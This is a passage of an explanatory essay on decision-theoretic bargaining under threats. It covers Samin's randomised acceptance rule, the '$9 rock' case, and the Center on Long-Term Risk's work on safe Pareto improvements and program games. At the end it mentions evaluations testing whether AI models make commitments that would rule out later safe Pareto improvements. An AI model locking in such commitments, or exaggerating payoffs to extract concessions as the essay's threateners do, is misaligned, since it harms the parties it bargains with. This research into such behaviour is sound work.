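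The derivation also assumes that a refusal ends the bargaining. Suppose the proposer can make a second offer, and she has resolved to accept nothing below $5 after a first refusal. If he offers $1 first and $5 second, he gets $9 with a probability of about 5/9 and $5 otherwise, an average of $7.22. Samin suggests that she reject every offer before the last and randomise only on that one. A reader objected that a proposer may have an honest reason to make another offer, such as an alternative that turned out worse than he expected, and that she can't always tell whether he does. Yudkowsky raised a related problem in 2013. Selling someone half as much at an unfairly low price doesn't deter him if he can buy the other half from another seller on the same terms.

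### Unknown payoffs and the $9 rock

To calculate how often to give in, the victim has to know the threatener's payoffs. Samin advises her to refuse if she knows nothing about them, and otherwise to give in rarely enough to be sure that she isn't rewarding the threat. Suppose Nuke's payoff is −100 for her but only −10 for the threatener. The limit on how often she can give in falls from 98 to 87 per cent. If she still gives in 98 per cent of the time, he averages 4.7, more than the 3 he would get from a deal. A threatener therefore has a reason to exaggerate how much carrying out the threat would hurt him. If she gives in only 87 per cent of the time to be safe, her average falls to −13.3.

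Another test case is a robot that, like a rock with "$9" painted on it, refuses any offer below $9. *Ultimatum Game* advises the proposer to offer $9 with a probability of at most 55 per cent, so that the robot gets less than $5 on average and nobody gains by building one. As with boulders in the road, this advice applies only if someone designed the obstacle.

A reader of Samin's post argued that the rock is more rational than a follower of logical decision theory (LDT), because the follower would settle for $1 and leave the rock with $9. The reader also claimed that no agent is rational in every problem. Another reader replied that a follower of Samin's rule leaves the rock with less than $5 on average. That removes the reason to become a rock, but someone who always gives in still gets $1 from it, while a follower of the rule averages only 56 cents. The general claim therefore seems correct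 if "rational" means doing best against every opponent, which PrudentBot couldn't do either. But the opponents that matter are the ones an agent is likely to meet. Against players who would demand $9 from someone who always gives in, following the rule is better than always giving in if more than one in ten of them would settle for $5 with a follower of the rule.

### What nobody has proved

Yudkowsky acknowledges that the rule lacks a proof. In a reply quoted in *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, a 2024 essay about whether voters should punish a candidate they prefer, he says that his analysis relies on theorems about LDT that "ought to be proven someday", but that nobody yet has the framework to prove them. Nobody has derived the solution to the Ultimatum game from first principles either. He adds that CDT can't derive Nash equilibrium from first principles, because a player has a reason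 to play her part only if she already assumes that the other will play his. That is a fair point about CDT, but it doesn't show that two followers of LDT would choose his rule. *Ultimatum Game* concedes that each might instead try to commit first.

DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that a player may also decline to take part in the 2013 procedure if he is confident that the other player would give in to his demands without it. If he agrees to it, she will know that a disagreement can no longer end in disaster, and he expects her to demand more. She could promise to demand no more than she would have without the procedure, but it is hard to prove what one would have done in a different situation.

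### Safe Pareto improvements

Some researchers accept that bargaining will sometimes fail and try to make failure less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with, and it doesn't require them to agree on what is fair. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the idea grew out of surrogate goals, which Oesterheld proposed in 2016 as decoys for threats.

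*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives another example. Two parties bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. A commenter replied that intelligent agents won't need such devices because Samin's rule already solves the problem. DiGiovanni repeated his earlier objection that a threatener may commit before learning the other party's policy.

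*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* shows how programs that read each other's code could reduce the losses from failing to agree. In its main example, two people want to meet and have three possible times. The first pays them 3 and 1, the second 1 and 3, and the third 1 each. If their programs choose different times, they get nothing. Each person may insist on the time he prefers because he expects the other to give way. A renegotiation program first works out what would happen if both programs followed their original instructions. If they would choose different times and the other program also renegotiates, it proposes an outcome that is better for both, such as the third time. The programs switch to that outcome if their proposals match.

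The players might then disagree about which improvement to choose. To avoid this, each program can announce a whole set of outcomes it would accept. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, neither player has a reason to reject programs that guarantee her at least her lowest payoff on the Pareto frontier. A player can offer the other this much without rewarding him for holding out, because he would get at least as much by giving in completely.

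The theorem's guarantee helps players only when failing to agree is worse for them than giving in completely. In the nuclear game, the lowest payoff on the frontier is 0, so two blackmailers who would otherwise have got −100 each would get at least 0. When two players divide $10, the guarantee doesn't help, because a player who gives in completely gets nothing, the same as if they fail to agree.

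Making failure less harmful may also encourage larger demands. In the Hawk–Dove game, suppose two Hawks got 0 each instead of −100. A Hawk would then do as well as a Dove against another Hawk, and would get 5 instead of 3 against a Dove. If this led everyone to become a Hawk, they would all get 0, while Doves would have got 3 each. DiGiovanni therefore considers what conditions a player's demands must meet before others will agree to an improvement. She might have to demand what she would have demanded if the other side had declined to take part, or what she would have demanded if she had also known beforehand that it would decline. Some researchers think the second condition is important, but DiGiovanni says the exact argument for it is unclear.

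Making failure less harmful would also undermine the random rule, just as a harmless substitute for Nuke would make threats more tempting. If a refusal left both players with 0 instead of −100, a victim would have to give in less than 60 per cent of the time to deter nuclear blackmail. Her refusals would no longer hurt her, but if she kept below that rate, the blackmailer would gain nothing by agreeing to the less harmful form of conflict.

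The theorem also depends on strong assumptions. The players submit their programs simultaneously, can check how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents, and are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni now thinks that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which leaves the other side with little to lose by bargaining harder. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, studied improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. They found efficient ways to determine, in some cases, whether an improvement exists, and proved that the problem is computationally hard in others.

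Empirical work has barely begun. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni explains how to test whether AI models make commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements later. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on the first such tests and a benchmark in development, and says that a shortage of researchers is slowing the work.
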